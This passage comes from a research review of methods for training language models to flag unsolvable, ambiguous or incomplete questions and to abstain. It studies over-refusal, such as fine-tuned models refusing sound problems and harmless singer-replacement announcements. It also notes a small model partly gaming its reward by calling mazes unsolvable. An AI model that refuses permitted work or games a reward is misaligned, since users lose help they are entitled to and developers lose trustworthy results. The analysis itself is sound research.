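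Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, gained much less. Its recognition of impossible problems rose from 41.7% to 76.4%, but its accuracy on solvable ones rose only from 23.0% to 25.5%. Its final average across the two is 50.9%, just above the 50% a program would get by always answering "unsolvable".

The maze results suggest that this model was partly doing that. It solved none of the solvable mazes, before or after training, yet recognised 95.2% of the impossible easy mazes and 79.0% of the impossible hard ones. The penalty was too small to discourage this. Of the 159 training mazes, 59 were impossible, so a model that can't solve any maze would get an average reward of (59 − 0.5 × 100) / 159, or about 0.06, by calling them all unsolvable, and nothing by trying to solve them.

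The method also worked on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which started out weaker. After about 400 training steps, its accuracy on solvable problems had risen from 15.9% to 51.3% and its recognition of impossible ones from 34.6% to 58.9%.

Two puzzle types that did not appear in training are a better test of how far the skill carries over. In the 8-Puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into order, which is impossible from half of all starting arrangements. After training, Qwen3-4B recognised 15.8% of the impossible arrangements, up from 0%. In Zebra Logic, where the player works out who owns what from a list of clues, it recognised 87.0% of the unsolvable puzzles, up from 69.0%. But it solved only 8.8% of the solvable Zebra puzzles, so it may have been calling many of those unsolvable too. The 1.7B model recognised 1% of the impossible 8-Puzzles after training, and its accuracy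 on solvable Zebra puzzles fell from 9.0% to 5.3%.

All these results come from prompts that tell the model it may reply "unsolvable". That permission has a large effect even without training. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested models on mathematics problems with a condition removed or contradicted, and compared their written verdicts with the output of a probe trained to read solvability from their activations. For Gemma 4 31B in English, the two agreed on 27% of the unsolvable problems under an ordinary prompt and on 76% when the prompt allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable. Models also wrongly refused some solvable problems. UnsolvableRL may therefore have taught models to use an option that the prompt offers, and they could flag fewer contradictions for a user who doesn't offer it.

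### Separating the effects of the data and the penalty

Peng and colleagues also trained versions without the impossible problems, without the penalty for false "unsolvable" replies, or without either. Each ran for 120 steps. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of solvable problems answered correctly and the second is the percentage of impossible problems recognised.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
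|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 38.8 | 23.0 / 41.7 |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7 / 62.6 | 22.2 / 68.8 |
| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 65.2 / 44.4 | 26.5 / 4.2 |
| Both kinds of problem, no penalty | 60.6 / 84.8 | 21.6 / 85.0 |
| Both kinds of problem, with penalty | 62.6 / 81.5 | 24.2 / 74.2 |

With no penalty, adding impossible problems raised recognition in Qwen3-4B from 62.6% to 84.8%, the study's clearest evidence for query injection. The effect was smaller in mathematics, where recognition rose from 24.0% to 30.8%, a difference of about three problems.

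When training used the penalty without impossible problems, the 1.7B model's recognition of such problems fell from 68.8% to 4.2%, which Peng and colleagues call "capability collapse". If every training problem is solvable, every reply of "unsolvable" is wrong and loses half a point, so the model learns never to give it. Training with the penalty must include impossible problems so that the model can learn when that reply is right.

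Even with both kinds of problem, the penalty's benefit was modest. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on solvable problems by 2 points but lowered its recognition of impossible ones by 3.3 points. In the 1.7B model, accuracy rose by 2.6 points and recognition fell by 10.8. In separate 40-step runs with Qwen3-4B, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 reduced recognition from 75.8% to 69.4% and increased accuracy on solvable problems by less than a point.

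Training on solvable problems alone, without the penalty, raised recognition in both Qwen models, which is surprising because ordinary training made all four models in the SUM experiments refuse less. Recognition also fell in the present study's Llama model, from 34.6% to 4.1%. The reward may explain why the result varies. On a solvable problem, a wrong answer and a false "unsolvable" both earn 0, so the training favours neither, and a model could drift towards either. Training with impossible problems and the penalty raised the Llama model's recognition to 46.3% after the same 120 steps, and its accuracy on solvable problems was 40.1%, almost the same as the 39.6% without them.

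The table gives less support to the idea that training on impossible problems makes models better at solving the others. Adding impossible problems raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on solvable problems by 2.9 points without the penalty, but lowered it by 2.6 points with the penalty. Most of the overall gain in accuracy probably came from practice on these types of puzzle. The comparison is slightly unfair to mixed training, because a model trained only on solvable problems gets nearly twice as much practice on them in the same number of steps. Peng and colleagues also ran the main experiments only once, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

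### Sound problems that models reject

The paper counts both wrong answers and solvable problems that the model calls "unsolvable" as failures, without separating them, so neither figure in these tables is an over-refusal rate. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a high over-refusal rate in a similar experiment.

Their method, R-Quest, trains one copy of a model to write mathematics problems and another to solve them. Many of the problems such systems write are accidentally flawed. In a sample of 1,317 flawed problems, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked information. The researchers first trained the solver, Qwen3-4B-Base, on a mixture of flawed and sound problems, using the same rewards as Peng and colleagues: 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, −0.5 for rejecting a sound problem and 0 for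 most other replies. They then mixed some of these examples into ten further rounds of training.

At the end of training, the solver rejected 86.4% of the flawed problems in a test set of 297 problems. The published balanced accuracy, 72.9%, is the average of that figure and the share of sound problems accepted, so that share must be about 59.5%. The solver rejected 152 of 176 flawed problems, but also 49 of 121 sound ones. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the labels, so a few of the 49 might really be flawed. Even so, a penalty of 0.5 clearly does not guarantee a low rate of false alarms.

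These rejections occurred when the prompt asked the model to check whether each problem was valid. With an ordinary prompt, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about the same after the first stage of training (47.1%) as before it (46.2%). A developer could therefore limit false alarms by asking for the check only when catching invalid problems matters more than wrongly rejecting some valid ones.

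Li, Huang and colleagues also found a sign that models respond similarly to flawed problems and hard ones. An earlier system, R-Zero, sampled several answers to each problem it wrote and kept the problems on which 30 to 80% of the answers agreed, using partial agreement as a measure of moderate difficulty. By the fifth round, 39.5% of the problems it wrote were valid, compared with only 27.6% of those it kept. Flawed problems were thus more likely than sound ones to produce partial agreement. Training on flawed problems could carry over to hard ones if both cause similar uncertainty, and this result suggests that in mathematics they sometimes do. It also helps to explain the false alarms, because a model that treats disagreement among its answers as a sign of a flaw will reject hard but sound problems.

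### The comparison with TruthRL

A developer can also reward abstention without using any flawed questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule from selective prediction theory, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%.

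Group comparison applies that rule without asking the model for a probability. If 12 responses include three right answers, seven wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.33, so the abstentions score above average and become more likely. With seven right answers and three wrong ones, the average is 0.33 and the abstentions become less likely. If wrong answers and abstentions both earned −1, training would treat them the same way.

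In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of the total, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version trained with no credit for abstaining gave 60.3% right answers and 39.5% wrong ones. The TruthRL model gave 3.7 points fewer right answers than that version but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. The two versions might also differ in what they know, but this is better evidence of self-knowledge than a high refusal rate on impossible puzzles.

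As expected, the model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher. At rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 points, it should answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, and it abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions. The researchers prefer a reward of 0 because it produced the best "truthfulness" score, but that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximise.

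TruthRL also depends on accurate grading. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on nearly everything. A checker that rejects many correct answers lowers the average reward for answering, which favors abstention. Mislabeled contradictions could have a similar effect in query injection.

Peng and colleagues trained their own models with TruthRL's reward and concluded that it causes over-refusal. For Qwen3-1.7B, they report 39.0% accuracy and an 18.58% refusal rate with TruthRL, compared with 45.5% and 10.58% for "our method". The figures for "our method" come from the version trained only on solvable problems, without the penalty. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the benefit of adding contradictions, although it may be a reasonable test of the two rewards for admitting that a problem is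 too hard.

It is also weak evidence of over-refusal, because "accuracy" here is the average of the scores on solvable and impossible problems. On solvable problems alone, the TruthRL version was right 22.9% of the time and the other version 22.2%. TruthRL scored lower only on impossible problems, where it replied "unsolvable" 55.0% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the other version. The averages for Qwen3-4B were closer, at 59.6% and 60.2%. A fairer comparison for query injection is with the full method after the same 120 steps, which averaged 72.0% in the larger model. A little over three quarters of the full method's advantage came from recognising impossible problems, and the rest from solving more of the solvable ones.

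### What "calibration" means in the paper

Peng and colleagues say their method balances the detection of impossible problems with "calibrated confidence", but neither the main paper nor its appendices report any confidence-based measure of calibration, such as ECE, AUROC or a Brier score. The models give no confidence values, and the researchers don't calculate any from token probabilities. The figure they present as a calibration analysis compares accuracy and refusal rates.

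On Hamiltonian cycles, the trained Qwen3-4B replied "beyond my capabilities" to 26.8% of all problems. It correctly called 94.5% of the impossible problems unsolvable, so nearly all these refusals must have been on solvable ones, and it must have refused at least 48% of those. Its accuracy on solvable problems still rose slightly, from 37.5% to 41.1%, which is indirect evidence that the refusals replaced wrong answers more than right ones.

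On competition mathematics, the same model never said that a problem was beyond it, although it failed on 30% of the solvable ones. It also never said so on hard mazes, where it failed on 34%. A well-calibrated model would probably have had low confidence in at least some of those answers. The untrained model had never said so on mathematics problems either, so reinforcement learning may have had no such responses to strengthen. As a remedy, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes pairing every failed attempt in training with an example of refusing the same problem. The refusal earns 0 and the failed attempt −1, so the model can learn from the contrast even if it never refuses on its own.

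In runs of 40 steps with a fixed target accuracy $\tau$, raising $\tau$ from 0.2 to 1.0 increased refusals from 10.4% to 16.3% of all problems, while the average score for correct replies fell only from 60.6% to 58.9%, so most of the extra refusals replaced replies that would have been wrong. The rising target that Peng and colleagues recommend made little difference to the final average score, which was 78.6%, compared with 78.4% for a target fixed at 0.4. The refusal rate was 6.9% with the rising target and 4.4% with the fixed one.

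Even where these refusals reflect self-knowledge, the contradictory problems may not have produced it. The reward for "beyond my capabilities" depends on how often the model solves each problem, so it trains the model on its own accuracy directly. Adding impossible problems to Qwen3-4B's training without the penalty slightly reduced its use of that reply, from 7.9% to 7.0%. Testing whether the impossible problems improved calibration would require training models with and without them, then comparing the models' confidence on the same solvable problems.

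## Supervised fine-tuning on impossible, ambiguous and incomplete requests

Supervised fine-tuning works even on models that refuse too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior, because the developer supplies the refusals. A few hundred examples can make a small model reject nearly every flawed request of a particular kind. The training can also make the model reject sound requests, especially when the data contain only refusals or when similar questions have conflicting labels.

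### Two names for one drug

Suppose a user says that Tylenol has bad new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. The request contradicts itself because Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen. A faulty batch from one manufacturer could justify a switch, but a side effect of the drug itself could not. A reader can spot this contradiction only by knowing that both names refer to the same drug, whereas the two lengths of the garden conflict in the text itself.

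Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models 50 requests of this kind. Their earlier work had found that the models could match brand and generic drug names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the misleading note every time, and Llama3-8B wrote it 47 times. Llama3-70B did best but rejected fewer than half of the requests. The researchers then added two hints to the prompt, one allowing the model to reject the request and one telling it to recall how the drug names are related. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 and explained that the drugs were the same.

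The fine-tuning taught smaller models to do this without the hints. Chen and colleagues took 50 pairs of drug names in both directions and collected responses from GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to prompts that included both hints. They paired each response with the same request without the hints, which gave 300 training examples. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B on them took less than an hour and cost under $10 in rented computing.

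On requests about 100 cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100% after fine-tuning, and the share of responses that rejected the request for the right reason rose from 5% to 79%. For Llama3-8B, the same measures rose from 30% to 99% and from 0% to 70%. Both models also rejected far more requests about singers, writers and places with two names. For example, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini declined to send travellers to New York City instead of the Big Apple, explaining that they are the same place. Because every request in these tests was flawed, the correct explanations are better evidence that the models had learned to look for the contradiction than the rejection rates are.

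Chen and colleagues also tested the models on 20 reasonable requests: ten about real drug recalls, five about imaginary event cancellations and five about government announcements. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that the training did not cause over-rejection.

The individual refusals suggest otherwise. Both models wrote all ten recall notices, but none of those requests asked people to switch drugs. GPT-4o-mini refused all five requests about cancelled concerts, although it had fulfilled them all before fine-tuning. It objected to announcing that Selena Gomez would replace Miley Cyrus, for example, because such a change would need planning and agreement. Llama3-8B had already refused four of the government announcements, and after fine-tuning it also refused four requests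 to announce a replacement singer. Replacing one singer with another has the same form as replacing one drug with another, so the models had probably learned, in part, to react to that form. All 300 training examples were flawed, and none showed a sensible request for a replacement.

### Invented terms

A developer can also train a model on questions about things that don't exist. These questions have a false premise rather than a contradiction. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) introduces HypoTermInstruct, a dataset built around invented terms such as "information cascade flux". One question asks how negative publicity affects a company's reputation during an information cascade flux. A good response explains the effect of negative publicity and says that the model has no information about the invented term.

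The researchers searched for each of 909 terms with Google, Bing and Brave and in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and cut the list to 676. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the questions. Llama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote answers from a prompt that identified the unknown term. The dataset has 11,151 questions, including some about real terms, and a model should answer those normally.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel ran an unusually well-controlled experiment on the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They tried 100 random training settings for each model and ran every setting twice, once with 68,856 examples from seven ordinary instruction datasets and once with HypoTermInstruct replacing 13% of those examples. The table gives the median difference between the paired runs, in percentage points.

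| Model | Handling of invented terms | True statements in biographies | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-trained | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

Gemma got much better at handling new invented terms, while Llama barely changed. The test covered topics and terms absent from training, but its questions had the same form as the training questions. Biographies are a better test of whether the caution carries over, because they contain no invented terms. The gain on biographies was less than one point in every model. In the paper's example, two versions of Llama wrongly call the singer Liam Payne an actor. The ordinary version goes on to invent a film role, while the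 HypoTermInstruct version stops there. But the researchers chose this example from the pair of runs with the largest difference.

Safety scores fell significantly only in the base models. The researchers suggest this is because the models learned from the data to help whenever they are certain, and the data included no refusals of harmful requests.

Over-refusal was modest. On questions about real terms, the share of responses saying the model lacked information rose by 0.10 to 1.84 points. The share that ignored the terms altogether fell by more, so the models gave a substantive answer 0.87 to 2.33 points more often. The real-term questions in the training data may have helped, but the experiment did not test training without them.

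Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel then trained probes to separate real from invented terms, easy from hard questions, and harmful from harmless requests. Fine-tuning made invented terms easier to detect, particularly in the later layers. They call the weights of the probe for invented terms the "uncertainty vector". Its cosine similarity with the vector for question difficulty was between −0.015 and 0.020 in the four models, about what two random directions would give. They take this to mean that a model can learn caution without losing knowledge.

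The same result is discouraging for calibration. If a model represents "this term doesn't exist" separately from "this question is hard", training on invented terms may not help it judge its answers to hard questions. Itai and colleagues found a considerably larger, though still small, overlap between ambiguity and missing knowledge (a cosine of 0.163). The comparison is rough because probes can separate the same two groups with quite different weights.

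### Questions that a model finds ambiguous

Researchers proposed two methods in 2024 for teaching models about ambiguity and missing information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, argue that whether a question looks ambiguous depends on the model's knowledge. For example, a model with information about national championships in both tennis and golf may treat "the national championship" as ambiguous, while a model with information about only one will treat it as clear. Their method, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity, therefore chooses different training questions for each model.

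The model first tries to answer a set of clear and ambiguous questions, and the researchers keep the ones it handles correctly. For each of the others, the model rewrites the question with more detail. For example, "How many pages in a brave new world?" becomes a question about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. The researchers then calculate

$$\text{information gain} = \mathcal{H}_x - \mathcal{H}_{\hat{x}}$$

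where $\mathcal{H}_x$ is the average entropy over the tokens of the original question and $\mathcal{H}_{\hat{x}}$ is the same average for the rewritten one. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If the added detail reduces it by more than a set threshold, the method treats the question as ambiguous, whatever human annotators decided. Supervised fine-tuning then uses equal numbers of these questions, paired with requests for clarification, and of the questions that the model had handled correctly.

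After training on 3,088 examples chosen this way, Llama 2 7B detected ambiguity better on all five test sets than after training on all 10,036 available examples with human labels, with F1 scores 1.7 to 5.0 points higher. The choice of questions mattered even among those that annotators had marked as ambiguous. Training on the ones with the least information gain gave an F1 score of 35.0 on questions with geographical ambiguity, compared with 39.3 for a random choice and 41.0 for the ones with the most. Teaching a model to ask for clarification seems to work less well when the training questions are not ambiguous to the model.

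All five test sets differed from the training data. In the first version of the paper, Kim and colleagues also reported results on new questions from the same source as the training questions. On these, the method did worse than training on an equally large random sample with human labels. Mistral 7B's F1 score was 50.3 with the method and 60.9 with the random sample. The method may therefore suit unfamiliar questions better than familiar ones.

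The entropy may also change when the model adds detail to a question that was already clear, because it measures how predictable the question's wording is. The training data can pair a clear question that the model answered wrongly with a request for clarification, which mixes doubt about the question with doubt about the answer.

Goloburda and colleagues later found that models mostly settle on one reading of an ambiguous question, which suggests that a method based on a model's own perception of ambiguity will tend to miss many ambiguities.

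### Teaching rejection first and answering second

Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, used questions paired with passages of text. They made incomplete examples by swapping passages between closely related questions. For instance, a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a passage about the 1905 theory of the effect. The passage is relevant but doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply "Not Provided".

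Their method, uncertainty-sensitive tuning, has two stages. The first trains the model only to label passages as "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". The second trains it on 300 answerable questions with additional instructions, such as a required tense or length. GPT-4 wrote the example responses and revised them until they followed every instruction. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of answerable questions that the model answered correctly, and the second is the percentage of unanswerable questions that it rejected.

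| Training | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 / 58.3 | 85.1 / 63.0 | 86.1 / 74.1 |
| First stage only | 52.4 / 84.4 | 77.5 / 75.8 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| First stage, then ordinary questions | 77.0 / 20.9 | 87.1 / 52.4 | 91.3 / 20.8 |
| Both stages | 79.7 / 93.0 | 87.3 / 75.3 | 87.6 / 81.2 |

The first stage made all three models too cautious. Training on ordinary question answering restored their accuracy but made them reject far fewer unanswerable questions than they had before any training. Llama 2 could still recognise insufficient passages 66.7% of the time, so it had mainly stopped acting on that recognition. Li and colleagues explain that every question in this training had an answer, so the instruction to say "Not Provided" never affected the response and the model learned to ignore it. The extra instructions in the second stage were meant to prevent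 this by making the model check every instruction.

The replies to answerable questions are some of the better evidence that training on incomplete questions can improve a model's judgement of its own answers. In Llama 2, wrong answers fell from 8.5% to 1.4% and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 18.9%, while right answers stayed at about 79%. The additional abstentions therefore mostly replaced errors. However, the second training stage gave the model direct practice in answering, and the study does not report whether the model's confidence became more accurate.

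The method restored accuracy less reliably in newer models. After training, Gemma 3 12B rejected 79.9% of unanswerable questions, up from 57.4%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 94.2% to 84.7%. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) also argue that such methods tie refusal to particular facts, which limits how widely the refusal generalises.

### When the labels contradict each other

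Another way to build training data starts from questions that all have answers. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, tests the model on each question. The training target is the correct answer for questions the model gets right and "I don't know" for those it gets wrong. The target therefore depends on which questions the model answers correctly, whereas the right response to the garden question is the same for every model.

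Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, explain how these labels can lead to over-refusal. Asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport, a model correctly answers "Chicago". It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer the O'Hare question and to say "I don't know" to the Rockford question. Because its internal representations of the two questions are very similar, the model may say "I don't know" to both after training.

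Both airport questions are clear and have an answer, and only the training signals contradict each other. A contradictory question, such as the one about the garden, can still have a consistent label, because every copy of it should get the same response.

Labels can also go out of date during training. In another of the paper's examples, a model is asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" and wrongly answers one, so its training target is "I don't know". Partway through training it would correctly answer three, but the target stays the same. To estimate how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. Among MMLU questions on which it had given the right option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. This figure is an upper limit on the share of labels that go out of date, because a small rise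 may not turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Their method, CRaFT, tries to remove both kinds of conflict. It first does this trial fine-tuning and discards the wrongly answered questions on which the model improves. From the remaining questions, it keeps the right answers that the model gives most consistently and the wrong ones that it gives least consistently. The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and refusals (the remainder).

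| Training | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0.0 |
| Ordinary answers only | 69.5 / 30.5 / 0.0 | 55.0 / 38.1 / 6.9 |
| R-Tuning's labels | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |

Training on R-Tuning's labels lowered the model's accuracy on TriviaQA by 21.4 points, but the labels were not the only cause. Training on ordinary answers alone lowered it by 11.8 points. Four fifths of the refusal-training examples had "I don't know" as the target, which would encourage refusals even if every label were right.

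CRaFT gave fewer right answers than R-Tuning's labels in seven of the eight comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, who present it as a remedy for over-refusal. It also gave fewer wrong answers in seven. On MMLU, its share of right answers was 10.6 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 12.0 points lower, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.9 times the credit for a right one. The researchers' score uses a penalty of about 2 here. CRaFT is better described as a more cautious method whose refusals fall somewhat more often on questions the model would have got wrong.

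An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, blame noise in the labels. A lucky guess can make a question look known, and a badly formatted answer can make it look unknown. Their method, GeoDe, trains a probe on the model's activations to separate known from unknown questions, then fine-tunes the model only on the quarter of questions farthest from the probe's boundary.

The researchers' reliability score combines success at answering known questions and declining unknown ones. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it was 77.6 when they used the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary, 74.6 with a quarter from the middle and 73.2 with the nearest quarter. Among the tenth of questions closest to the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so those labels had little connection with anything it could detect in the model. R-Tuning scored 75.0, and a simpler filter, which keeps only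 questions that the model gets always right or always wrong in ten attempts, scored 76.2. Removing noisy labels therefore improves reliability modestly.

GeoDe did not remove the trade-off between errors and refusals either. In a test with retrieved documents, one version gave fewer wrong answers than R-Tuning (9.2% versus 11.8%) but also fewer right answers (55.8% versus 61.0%). An and colleagues found that increasing the share of answered examples in the training data raised both right and wrong answers, and they conclude that this kind of fine-tuning cannot eliminate both over-refusal and made-up answers.

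Their tests also show abstention carrying over in the opposite direction from query injection. R-Tuning uses only questions with answers, but after this training Llama 3 8B abstained on 98.1% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, compared with 50.9% when a prompt told it to abstain if unsure. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 82.6% and 74.4%. These results cover only questions that call for abstention, so a general tendency to abstain could explain much of the increase.

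### A few influential answers

Ordinary fine-tuning data can contain unanswerable questions that nobody added deliberately, often paired with confident answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the training examples that most affect abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

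$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $f$ measures how much probability the model assigns to the desired abstentions on 300 separate questions, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the training loss on example $z$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight will increase abstention. One example with a negative score pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with an answer that confidently compares them.

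Deleting such examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect in the four models, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters, but rewriting their answers did. The models abstained more on unanswerable questions when Luo and colleagues replaced the answers to the most influential 2.5% of examples with abstentions, and less when they replaced them with answers that encouraged the model to respond. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

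The extra abstentions occurred mostly on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two types that the researchers had used to measure influence. Abstention changed much less on questions with missing context, so a developer who wants a model to notice missing facts probably needs training examples that lack them. Rewriting random examples raised abstention more broadly. This fits the account of conflicting labels, because a random question is more likely to be sound, and marking it "I don't know" teaches the model to decline similar questions.

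### Answerable near-copies

A contrast example is an answerable near-copy of a flawed question, such as the garden question with only one length. The developer pairs the flawed question with a reply that points out the conflict, and pairs the near-copy with its answer.

The two garden questions, like the airport questions, are similar but have different targets. However, the garden questions contain the reason for their labels, so a model can satisfy both by checking whether the lengths agree, but not by relying on topic or style. Nothing in the wording of the airport questions shows which one the model will get right, so it can satisfy both labels only if its activations contain some sign of which question it can answer correctly. Contrast examples are therefore well suited to contradictions and missing facts, but less suited to gaps in knowledge.

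The drug study shows what can happen without them. If its training set had also included requests for sensible replacements, such as one singer for another or a different drug for one with side effects, the form of the request would have been useless as a cue. UnsolvableRL's penalty for false rejections depended on a similar mix of solvable and impossible problems.

Training on near-copies can still lower accuracy on answerable questions. Li, Tang and Yang's first stage used equal numbers of matching and mismatched passages, yet Llama 2's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 79.3% to 52.4%. That stage trained the model to write only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient", not to answer the questions. HypoTermInstruct included full answers to its real-term questions, and models trained on it became only slightly more likely to deny knowing a real term. The two studies differ in too many ways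 to show whether the full answers made the difference, but it seems safer to pair each near-copy with the answer a user would want.

A developer can also make refusals adjustable after training. Cohen and colleagues (2024) and Huang and colleagues (2025), whose methods An and colleagues summarise, added a rejection token to the model's vocabulary. Training shifts probability towards this token when the model is uncertain. An ordinary refusal can be worded in many ways, which splits its probability among them, whereas a single token gives one number to compare with a threshold. For example, a medical service could decline whenever the token's probability is above 0.2, and a trivia game only when it is above 0.5, so at 0.3 only the medical service would decline. The probability still depends on the training labels, so conflicting labels would make it less reliable. A developer would also have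 to check whether it matches the model's error rate.

Near-copies are just as useful in testing. CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, covers requests that a model should not simply comply with. Li, Tang and Yang tested their models on 302 of its unanswerable questions, and the two-stage training changed each model's score by only about one question. The scores started at 94% or higher, which left little room for improvement, and the test included no answerable questions. Kim and colleagues measured over-refusal more directly, by counting the clear questions that a model answered correctly before training but asked for clarification on afterwards. Their method generally had the lowest over-refusal rate of the trained models they compared.

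## Direct measurements of calibration

No published study seems to have trained a model to abstain on flawed questions and reported its ECE or AUROC on answerable ones before and after training. Liang and colleagues describe their method as calibrated, but they do not report this comparison either. The closest evidence comes from experiments that reward something other than abstention, or that train a probe instead of the model.

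### Missing evidence and a reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. The researchers removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third. The target for these incomplete questions was still the original answer, and abstaining received no reward.

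They compared the ordinary reward, which counts only correctness, with one called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). RLCR also asks the model to state a confidence $q$ and subtracts the squared error of that number:

$$r = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 10% chance of being right, reporting a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.63 on average and reporting 0.1 earns 0.01. The best report is always the true chance $p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. The model therefore also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, it could earn the maximum by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

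The table shows averages over six other sets of questions, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration got worse with the ordinary reward, even though most of the training questions lacked evidence. The ECE of 0.46 equals the share of wrong answers, as it would for a model that always reported about 100% confidence. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only to 0.39. Training on incomplete questions was therefore not enough to improve calibration, and most of the improvement came from rewarding accurate confidence.

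Removing paragraphs from the HotpotQA training questions may not have been necessary to improve calibration. Damani and colleagues also used RLCR on 15,000 ordinary mathematics problems, and average ECE on five other sets of questions fell from 0.45 to 0.25. Average AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.60, a smaller gain than after training on HotpotQA. The missing paragraphs might explain the difference, but the two averages cover different questions, and the study does not include a model trained on HotpotQA with all the evidence in place.

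### What a probe learns from ambiguity

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) tested whether a probe trained to recognise ambiguous questions could also predict wrong answers, as it could if ambiguity and missing knowledge produced similar activations. The test was part of work on a related problem. Strong models answer most available questions correctly, which leaves few errors for training a probe to predict them. The researchers simulated this shortage with 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions, on which Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B all scored over 90%. A probe trained on these questions predicted correct answers almost everywhere. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Llama was right 24.7% of the time and one such probe had an ECE of 0.728.

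Their main remedy is to make a copy of the model worse at the easy questions, train the probe on the copy's activations and mistakes, and then apply the probe to the intact model. They weakened the copies in two ways:

- Dropout sets a random share of values to zero, here 10 to 16% of those in the parts of the model that pass information between tokens.
- Unlearning reverses the usual training update, so that each step makes the correct answer less probable. The researchers did this with 11,679 science questions but no common-sense ones, so the probe saw the copy in both uncertain and confident states.

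The researchers had no hard questions to tune these methods on, so they chose the settings that made the probe's confidence vary most on easy questions.

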